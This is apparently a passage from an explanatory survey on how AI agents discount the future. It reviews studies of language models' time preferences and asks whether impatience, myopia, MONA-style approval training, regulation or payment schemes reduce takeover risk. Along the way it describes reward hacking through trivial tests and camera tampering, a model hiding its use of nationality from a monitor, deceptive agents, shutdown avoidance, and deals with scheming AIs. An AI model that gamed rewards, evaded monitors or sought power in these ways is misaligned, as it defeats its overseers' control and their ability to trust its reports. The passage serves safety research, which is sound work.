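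People's own choices cannot show whether this intuition is right, since nobody can change the past. If past enjoyment counts, the shrinking weights amount to treating the sisters equally over their whole lives.

### People who are not there yet

The case for shrinking weights is weaker when the people change. An agent that follows them for ever carries out the wishes of whoever was present when it started, and later people have no say. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent gradually forgets. At each step it updates each principal's weight to

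η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

where γᵢ is the principal's discount factor, γ is the agent's own, and the fresh weight is the one the principal would get if the agent started now. With η = 1 the agent never forgets, and with η = 0 it starts afresh at every step.

Pitis tests this on a version of the procrastinator example in which tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the people the agent serves come to value play only as an occasional treat and to discount it no more steeply than work.

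| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, later people eventually get the occasional play they want. The first decision-maker gives up almost nothing, because even for work, a reward 51 steps away has a weight of less than 0.5%. But the theory does not determine η or the agent's own discount factor. Pitis treats the choice of that factor as an ethical question and does not answer it.

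Historical discounting also gives later people a say only over what earlier generations have left. Millner and Heal imagine a nation that finds enough oil to last for generations. Its citizens differ in how much they care about posterity, and each generation decides how much to extract. If an agent averages the views of the living, the weight it gives later people depends on who happens to be alive. Suppose half the citizens would discount benefits to later generations at 5% a year and half would not discount them. Averaging the weights they would assign gives a benefit a century away about 50% of full weight. If all the citizens would discount at 5%, the benefit gets 0.6%, and they may use up the oil before anyone who objects is born.

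Millner and Heal think fixed weights may describe well how successive generations decide, but they do not recommend them. They propose instead to add up the lifetime utilities of everyone, including people not yet born. Each person's discount rate then applies to that person's own life, and living people's opinions about how much posterity matters no longer count. An agent built this way could still follow the wishes of a client who wants to spend a pension early. It would not treat the client's impatience as a reason to give less weight to somebody else's life, so its designers would have to choose the weights for people nobody can yet ask.

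## Do today's language models discount the future?

A language model may well manage a client's pension, and few clients will tell it how to weigh benefits this year against benefits in 2050. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that nobody can specify their preferences in advance for every decision they delegate. Where it has no instructions, the model uses some default, and if many people use the same model, that default can affect whole markets.

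Researchers measure a model's default attitude to delay with a test from psychology. They offer it a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and repeat the question with different sums and delays. For each delay, they look for the indifference point, the later sum at which the model switches from taking the money now to waiting. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, it gives a dollar in a year two thirds of the weight of a dollar now. Researchers then check which formula best fits the weights at several delays. In this example, the indifference point for a five-year delay would be about $7,600 under exponential discounting and $3,500 under hyperbolic discounting.

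### What the shape of the curve shows

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. A hyperbolic formula fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential one fitted them badly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger, but the main analysis excluded models that didn't give consistent curves.

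Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a good fit to a hyperbolic curve doesn't show this without the value of k, which determines how steep the curve is. Suppose one model discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.5 per month and another discounts exponentially at 1% a month. Over five years, the longest delay in the test, a dollar keeps about 3% of its weight for the hyperbolic model and 55% for the exponential one. The hyperbolic model gives the dollar more weight than the exponential one does only at delays of more than about 47 years.

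Hyperbolic curves often fit people's choices too, and people discount steeply, so a model's patience has to be judged by the size of its discount rate, k, rather than by the shape of its curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between sooner and later sums. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013 per day, at which $100 in six months is worth about $30 now. The models were more patient, with a k three to eight times lower, so the same payment was worth between about $56 and $77 to them.

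A hyperbolic curve may come from something other than a preference for earlier money. An agent produces the same curve if it doubts that the payment will arrive and doesn't know how large the risk is, and roughly the same curve if it allows for a fixed cost of waiting. If an agent values the trouble of keeping track of a later payment at $2, it will want an extra $2 whether the wait is one month or five years. On a $100 payment, that looks like a discount rate of about 24% a year over one month and 0.4% a year over five years.

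The curve also does not show that a model would abandon its plans. To test that, the researchers would have to tell the model that the time had passed and then offer the choice again.

### Choosing for a user

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to give their reasons. The later sum rose in small steps, from $100.10 to $105 for a one-month wait and from $111 to $250 for five years. Each model answered each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order.

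The researchers then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if a single rate explains every choice. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Sum in five years worth $100 now at that rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $121 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $128 | 0.98 |
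| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $130 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | $131 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | $145 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $176 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $177 | 0.80 |

Fourteen of the 16 models had discount rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, and newer models tended to be more reliable. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was an exception, partly because it was especially reluctant to wait a month. Fish and colleagues suggest that it may have allowed for the trouble of switching to the later payment, as in the $2 example above.

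These rates are close to what people can earn on ordinary savings and investments, so the models may be comparing the offer with what the user could earn by saving the $100. A model that does this will recommend waiting whenever the offer beats that return. This is good advice for anyone who can save and borrow at that return, however patient they are, so a rate of 5% is compatible with a δ of zero.

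Models can also follow a different rate if the user states one. Fish and colleagues told 15 models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular rate between 1% and 20%, then offered sums close to the indifference point for that rate. The models chose correctly between 94% and 100% of the time. Adding a user's name to the prompt barely changed the implied rate. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in that rate.

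Clients who know what discount rate they want can therefore usually get it by asking. Everyone else gets the model's default rate, and the defaults differ enough to change the advice. A model applying GPT-5's default rate would recommend waiting five years for $150 over taking $100 now, while one applying Gemini 3 Pro Preview's would recommend taking the $100.

### The same model under different questions

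Results from other tests are less orderly. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model to name the question at which it would first switch to the later payment. They told the model to be "future-oriented" in some trials and "present-oriented" in others, and measured how much its discount factor changed.

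The list could record a shift of at most 0.33, from a discount factor of 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

Yet GPT-4o chose correctly 98% of the time when Fish and colleagues gave it an interest rate. The difference may be due to the task. "Future-oriented" is vaguer than "5% a year", and Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number with no explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers would have to compare eight offers without writing out any working. The two models that succeeded can both reason first.

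The list also cannot measure discount factors above 0.95 for a wait of three or four weeks. A factor of 0.95 over that wait compounds to about a half or less over a year. An agent that discounted at 5% a year would have a four-week factor of about 0.996, so its results on the list would look the same as those of an agent whose concern halved with each year of delay.

Anyone who discounts should require more extra money for a longer wait, but *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the open models it tested did not. The study offered models with 4 to 70 billion parameters sums of up to $85, with waits of up to 180 days, and estimated how the chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the extra money. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, required less for a longer wait, even when it reasoned first. The larger Qwen3-8B showed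 the expected pattern most clearly, though the amount it required changed when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

The later sums in these offers were too generous to measure a patient agent's discount rate. An agent that discounted at 5% a year should have accepted the later sum in every pairing but one, $54 now against $55 in 180 days. If it sometimes took the earlier sum by mistake, the fitted curve would mostly reflect those mistakes. The test is better at detecting confused choices, and Qwen3-4B's choices look confused.

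*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using a formula with a discount factor for each period of delay and a separate multiplier for anything that isn't immediate. The models clustered at the patient end of both scales. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and two other models had discount factors above 1, which means they would choose slightly less money later over more money now. A very high patience score can be a sign of error, because someone who can keep the money until later has no reason to choose the smaller amount, however patient they are.

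Even models that handle such questions sensibly seem to give different rates on different tests. On the Kirby questionnaire, $100 in six months was worth at most about $77 to the models. At the rates Fish and colleagues found, it would be worth $94 to $98. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of models. The wording may explain part of the gap. Asking a model to choose for a user and give reasons encourages it to calculate with interest rates, while a psychological questionnaire may encourage it to answer as a person would.

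### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine a language model's activations, which are the values each of its layers computes as the model works toward an answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied these in a version of Qwen3-4B that does not reason before answering.

Simple classifiers using only the model's activations could tell short-term from long-term options, and the best one, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers copied activations from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. The attention component of layer 24, which moves information between words, had one of the largest effects. The model also represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. This ordered scale became a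 preference for either the short or the long term at the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

The four methods used to locate this preference all identified layers 17 to 35, about half of the model. Much of that region also carried unrelated information about whether a chain of reasoning had been reliable so far. It is therefore too early to conclude that a part of the model is devoted to patience.

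Rios-Sialer and colleagues could still push the model towards the short term or the long term by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations as it ran. A long-term push at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. The model's open-ended answers also shifted from dealing with emergencies towards long-range strategy, but a slightly stronger push made its writing worse.

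The same model represents time in some detail, but it made little use of that information in a simple planning test. The researchers gave it a deadline and offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive before it, but the model chose the larger sum in about half of cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum to $500,000 made almost no difference. Of the 29 other models tested, only some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

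### Whose preference is it?

A language model has nothing to spend money on. When it chooses $110 next month over $100 today, it might be giving advice, calculating interest, imitating a person or expressing its own preference, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

If a model is calculating interest, its answer should change with the return on savings. Fish and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, at least for choices made for a user. If the model is imitating someone, its answer should change with the role it plays. In Mazyaki and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more impatient when told to imagine living through a national disaster, and more patient when told to act as a finance minister. But telling models that they were in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference. Imitation cannot fully explain the answers either, since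 models' discount rates on the Kirby questionnaire were well below people's.

A model's own preferences should stay much the same when irrelevant details change. Buchanan and Foster tested this for risk by having 12 models choose between investments. Every model was averse to risk, and its ranking of the options was fairly stable. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when that option moved within the list or when a plainly worse third option was added. These shifts altered the choice only when the model was close to indifferent. Researchers calculate discount rates from indifference points, so if time preferences have the same weakness, it could affect the estimated rates. Fish and colleagues reversed the order in half the trials, which balances the effect of order but doesn't remove it.

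Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that target. A developer could probably set a discount rate in the same way. The default rate would then be a design decision, and users would have reason to ask what it was.

Questions about money are a poor test of pure time preference because people can save and borrow money. A better test would use something nobody can store or trade, such as pain. A researcher could ask a model to choose between sparing a stranger an hour of pain this year and sparing them 61 minutes of the same pain in ten years, with both certain to work and the stranger equally well off at both dates. A model that consistently chose this year would be discounting the pain itself, although it might be imitating someone who does.

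Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to how a model acts over a series of decisions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three recent open models play games of up to five rounds, including one in which two players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. A model that takes too much in the first round may discount later rounds, give little weight to its partner's payoff, or fail to think ahead. They therefore estimated a discount factor together with the model's other values and the chance that it plans only one step ahead. The explanations are still hard to separate, because an agent that plans one step ahead makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of zero.

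Abels and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about fairness, generosity and the environment. The models' answers did not consistently predict how they played the games, but their behaviour in one game helped predict their behaviour in the others. The study did not test this for time preference, but the result suggests that an agent's stated choice between $100 now and $110 next month may be a poor guide to its patience in long tasks.

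## Would a steep discount rate make an AI agent safer?

If developers can choose a model's discount rate, they could make it impatient. The case for doing so is that gaining power usually takes time. An agent that wanted to control a large company would first have to spend months or years acquiring money and influence. If it gives almost no weight to anything that far ahead, it has little reason to start.

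The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions under which an AI system would have a rational motive to take over. The agent must care about results far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and for the power to be useful. An agent that only wants to fetch someone a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that would take longer than that. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk are weak here because they often assume that an agent will care about the whole future of the universe, when a task such as making money over the next year gives it a horizon of only about a year.

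One online commenter estimated how impatient an agent would have to be to forgo a takeover. Suppose the agent wants paperclips, and the weight it gives them halves with each fixed period of delay, called the half-life. Converting the whole Earth into paperclips might be worth about 10³⁰ times as much to it as carrying on as before. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is also about 10³⁰, the agent should not attempt a takeover that would take more than about 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one day, that rules out plans longer than about 100 days. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, it rules out only plans longer than about 1,350 years, so the rates that economists argue over would offer no protection.

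The commenter suggested giving prototypes a very short half-life and lengthening it as researchers grew more confident. But a prototype may behave well only because it is impatient, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a more patient version would behave.

### Staying open to trade

Perplexed, who elsewhere hoped that machines would learn their values from people, once advised hard-wiring a steep discount rate into every AI to preserve people's bargaining power. Patient agents save and invest, and may eventually accumulate so much that they no longer need anything from people, whereas an impatient agent spends what it earns and has to keep earning more from people. Perplexed expected people's wishes to change in ways no programmer could foresee, so people would need something to offer a machine in return for doing things nobody had planned.

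Tim Tyler answered that the machine would soon have all the bargaining power. Perplexed's plan does seem to depend on the machine being unable to take what it would otherwise have to earn. An impatient machine that could seize a large reward immediately would have more reason to do so than a patient one, which would also consider the trade it would lose later.

### What an impatient agent neglects

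A steep discount rate makes an agent ignore distant harm as well as distant benefits. Suppose an agent with a half-life of one day can gain one unit of utility now through an action that causes steady harm every day from the tenth day onwards. Together, those days have 1/512 of today's weight, so the agent will accept up to 512 units of harm a day. Even an agent that cares about people's welfare could do this if it discounts their welfare at the same rate.

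Perplexed's version partly avoids this problem, because it applies the steep rate only to rewards such as praise and discounts people's welfare at their own rates. But an agent with two aims and two discount rates faces the procrastinator's problem that Pitis described. If it solves that problem by changing the weights on its aims over time, the aim with the lower discount rate comes to dominate, and praise soon has little influence on the agent.

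A steep discount rate also doesn't ensure that the programs an agent writes will be impatient. An exponential discounter has no reason to make itself more patient, since that would not bring it better results now, but it also has little reason to make its programs impatient. If its discounting has a half-life of one day, everything a new program does after its first ten days has less than 0.1% of the total weight. The agent will care that the program starts work promptly, but hardly at all about what goals it has the following month.

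### When power pays for itself early

An agent that looks only a few days ahead could still follow a long plan for years if each step brought a small immediate gain.

Let g be the rate at which an agent's power grows if it invests in power, c the share of its output that it gives up to do so, and δ its discount rate. If it never invests, it gets a steady output of one unit per day, which is worth 1/δ. If it always invests, it gets only 1 − c at first, but this amount grows at the rate g. As long as g is less than δ, the growing stream is worth (1 − c)/(δ − g). Investing is better if

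(1 − c)/(δ − g) > 1/δ, which simplifies to g > cδ

Suppose the agent discounts at 5% a day, so that a result a year away has less than a fifty-millionth of its full weight. Investing takes 10% of its output and makes its power grow by 1% a day. This growth rate is higher than cδ, which is 0.5%, so the agent does better by investing. Investing is worth 0.9/0.04 = 22.5 units, against 1/0.05 = 20 for not investing. After a year the agent is about 38 times as powerful as when it started, even though it gave almost no weight to results that far away.

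If investing took half of the agent's output, cδ would be 2.5% and the agent would not invest. A steep discount rate is therefore most effective at deterring an agent from pursuing power when it has to choose between power and its goal. When the same activity serves both, c is close to zero and almost no discount rate is steep enough. A designer would have to know both c and g to pick a safe rate, and both could change as the agent found new opportunities.

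A steep discount rate may also do more to prevent an agent from hoarding resources than to make it accept being switched off. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues about which actions are best under most ways of assigning rewards to states. Turner and colleagues show that, for any discount factor, most assignments favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. They conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense, but only when the factor is close to 1, meaning that the agent discounts the future very little.

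In one example, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down permanently. If it barely looks past its next move, it picks whichever option has the highest reward, and shutdown comes first in only a third of the possible reward rankings. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting rankings, because designers do not assign rewards at random. If the designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, the same method would suggest that most agents prefer to go there.

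### The cost to useful work

Many of the jobs people want AI agents to do take weeks or years. If an agent discounts future utility with a half-life of one day, a software project that it will finish in a week is worth 1/128 of its full value to the agent now. The agent would rather have a result today that is worth only 1% as much as the finished project. Developers who want an agent to run a company or a series of experiments will therefore be under pressure to make it more patient.

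For some jobs, a short horizon works better than a steep discount rate. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* considers an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and gives it a date after which its utility is zero. Before that date it need not discount. If a plan to gain power would take longer than the time remaining, the plan is worthless to the oracle, however large the payoff. No exponential discount can guarantee this. The oracle might tell its operators about the plan if it gained something by doing so, since it has no use for the plan itself. It would need a reliable clock, and like any agent with a cut-off, it would be indifferent to what its answers caused after that date.

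### Agents that care only about the present step

The extreme case is a myopic agent, which gives no weight to anything after its current step or task. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes such an agent as having "a time discount rate of zero", but the correct term is a discount factor of zero, because an agent with a discount rate of zero would value future utility as much as present utility.

Researchers hope that myopia would remove an agent's motive for deception during training. An agent that hides its real goals to pursue them later gives up something now for a future gain, which a myopic agent should never do. *Open Problems with Myopia* tests the idea with a button that a myopic agent should always press, because pressing it gives the agent 1 point in the current episode (one run of its task) and takes away 10 points in the next.

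A steep discount rate might not make an AI agent safer, because even an agent that cares only about the current episode might act as if it cared about later ones. Suppose that pressing a button gives the agent 1 point in this episode but takes 10 points from it in the next. If the agent believes that its earlier self reasoned exactly as it does, it may treat its own choice as settling what its earlier self did. Pressing would then mean gaining 1 point and losing 10, because its earlier self would have pressed too, while refraining would mean getting 0. The agent may therefore refrain. Uncertainty about the time could have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 points from the agent at every step after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has already passed that step, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain.

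Myopia also doesn't determine the agent's goal. An agent can be perfectly myopic and still never press the button, if its goal at every moment is not to press it. A designer therefore has to check the agent's goal as well as its time horizon.

Short-sighted training does not always produce a short-sighted agent. *Non-myopia stories* describes an imaginary developer who updates 100 stamp-collecting programs every ten days according to their recent performance. These updates favour programs that collect stamps within the ten days. But every fifty days the developer also replaces the 50 worst programs with copies of the 50 best, which favours programs that gave up stamps early to collect more later. In experiments, David Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of replacement to training sometimes made programs less short-sighted.

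### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

A myopic agent can still do long tasks if somebody else judges which steps will be useful later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method on this principle at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

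where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Nothing that actually happens afterwards counts towards the score for that action, so the discount factor is zero. The agent can learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Suppose a program first writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software, earning more if it passes. The overseer gives 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for easy ones. The software then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. With a discount factor of γ, easy tests are better for the program if

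0.8 + γ > 0.9 + 0.6γ

that is, if γ is above 0.25. Even a factor of 0.3, which is extremely steep, would teach the program to write easy tests. With a factor of zero it writes thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its software did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better software.

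In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and matched the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Both training methods produced summaries that satisfied the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model changed its decisions, so it was still using nationality. The MONA model's decisions hardly changed, and it scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

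The third experiment varied the horizon. A simple agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. With a horizon of one step, it did as its designers intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to tamper with the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, though, it performed well at some horizons without tampering.

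These results depend on the overseer judging the plan rather than its outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model later made. The model then learned to use nationality again, even though its own horizon was still one step.

MONA does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. Designers have to keep each step small enough for someone to evaluate. The method also rules out good plans that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

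### Restricting long-term planners

Governments could also limit how far ahead the most capable agents plan. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that a capable agent with long-term goals has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They would also require developers to report on such work and would put strict controls on the resources it needs.

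Developers could still build agents with short horizons under this proposal, but a regulator would have to distinguish them from agents with long horizons. A limit in calendar time would also do little to restrict a program that can do a month of human work in an afternoon. *Position (2025)* proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. A regulator could count those actions more easily than measure an agent's discount rate, although an agent that asks permission at every step may still have a long-term goal.

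### Paying agents to cooperate

A different approach is to make agents averse to risk instead of delay. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, considers an agent with goals its developers did not intend that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. A steep discount rate would still leave the required offer very large. If the agent had to wait ten years for the resources from a takeover, and its value for later resources fell by a third each year, it would still want almost 1% of the universe today.

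Forethought suggests training the agent to value wealth according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects later. This utility never exceeds 1, and $394 already gives 0.98, so the universe is hardly better than $394. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep a promise to pay x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

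0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. Forethought gives the figure as $394.

The developers could pay this as a wage. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a permanent income of $39.40 a year, or about 10 cents a day, is worth $394 today. They could instead pay a single sum later, after checking the agent's work. The table shows how the cost of each option depends on the agent's discounting.

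| Present value of $1 in a year | Daily wage worth $394 now | Single payment in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 91 cents (a 10% rate) | 10 cents | $633 |
| 67 cents | 44 cents | about $3,000 |
| 50 cents | 75 cents | about $12,600 |
| 0.02 cents (value halves every month) | $9 | about $450 quintillion |

Even a very impatient agent would work for a modest wage if paid promptly, but a payment delayed by five years would have to be larger than anyone could afford. This matters most for work that takes years to evaluate, such as research on how to make later AI systems safe. If developers pay at once, the agent can hand in bad work and keep the money, but if they wait until they have evaluated the work, an impatient agent places almost no value on the promised payment.

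Impatience also does little to make a takeover less attractive to this agent. Suppose success would bring $1,000 trillion in ten years. For that to be worth only $100 to the agent today, its discounting would have to halve the value about 43 times, or roughly every three months. At that rate, a payment five years away would have to be about $300 million to secure cooperation. Developers who want to pay for long-term work therefore have reason to keep the agent fairly patient and rely on its aversion to risk.

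Forethought's training method lets them choose both. It pays the agent real money during training and sets each payment so that higher reward also means higher utility under the formula above. The calculation includes a separate discount factor for payments. It is uncertain whether an agent would learn this attitude and apply it to much larger stakes. In early experiments, language models that learned risk aversion from small gambles substantially but imperfectly carried it over to enormous ones.

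The impatience that Perplexed hoped would keep machines open to trade could leave them open to trade with anyone. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that people or other AI systems trying to take power could win over agents that are easily satisfied. Forethought replies that a risk-averse agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, and would usually trust its developers more than a stranger. Impatience weakens this reply. If the value of money to the agent falls by a third each year, its developers' promise of $633 in five years is worth only $83 to it now, so a stranger offering $100 today can outbid them if the agent trusts both equally.

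Payment may work best while AI systems are still weak. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) argue that AI systems that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over may have no better option than a deal. Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, adds that a generous offer can partly make up for doubts about whether the developers will pay. Under Forethought's utility function, there is a strict limit to how much a generous offer can help. If the agent thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and the developers have only a 49% chance of keeping their promise, it will refuse any sum, however soon they offer to pay it.
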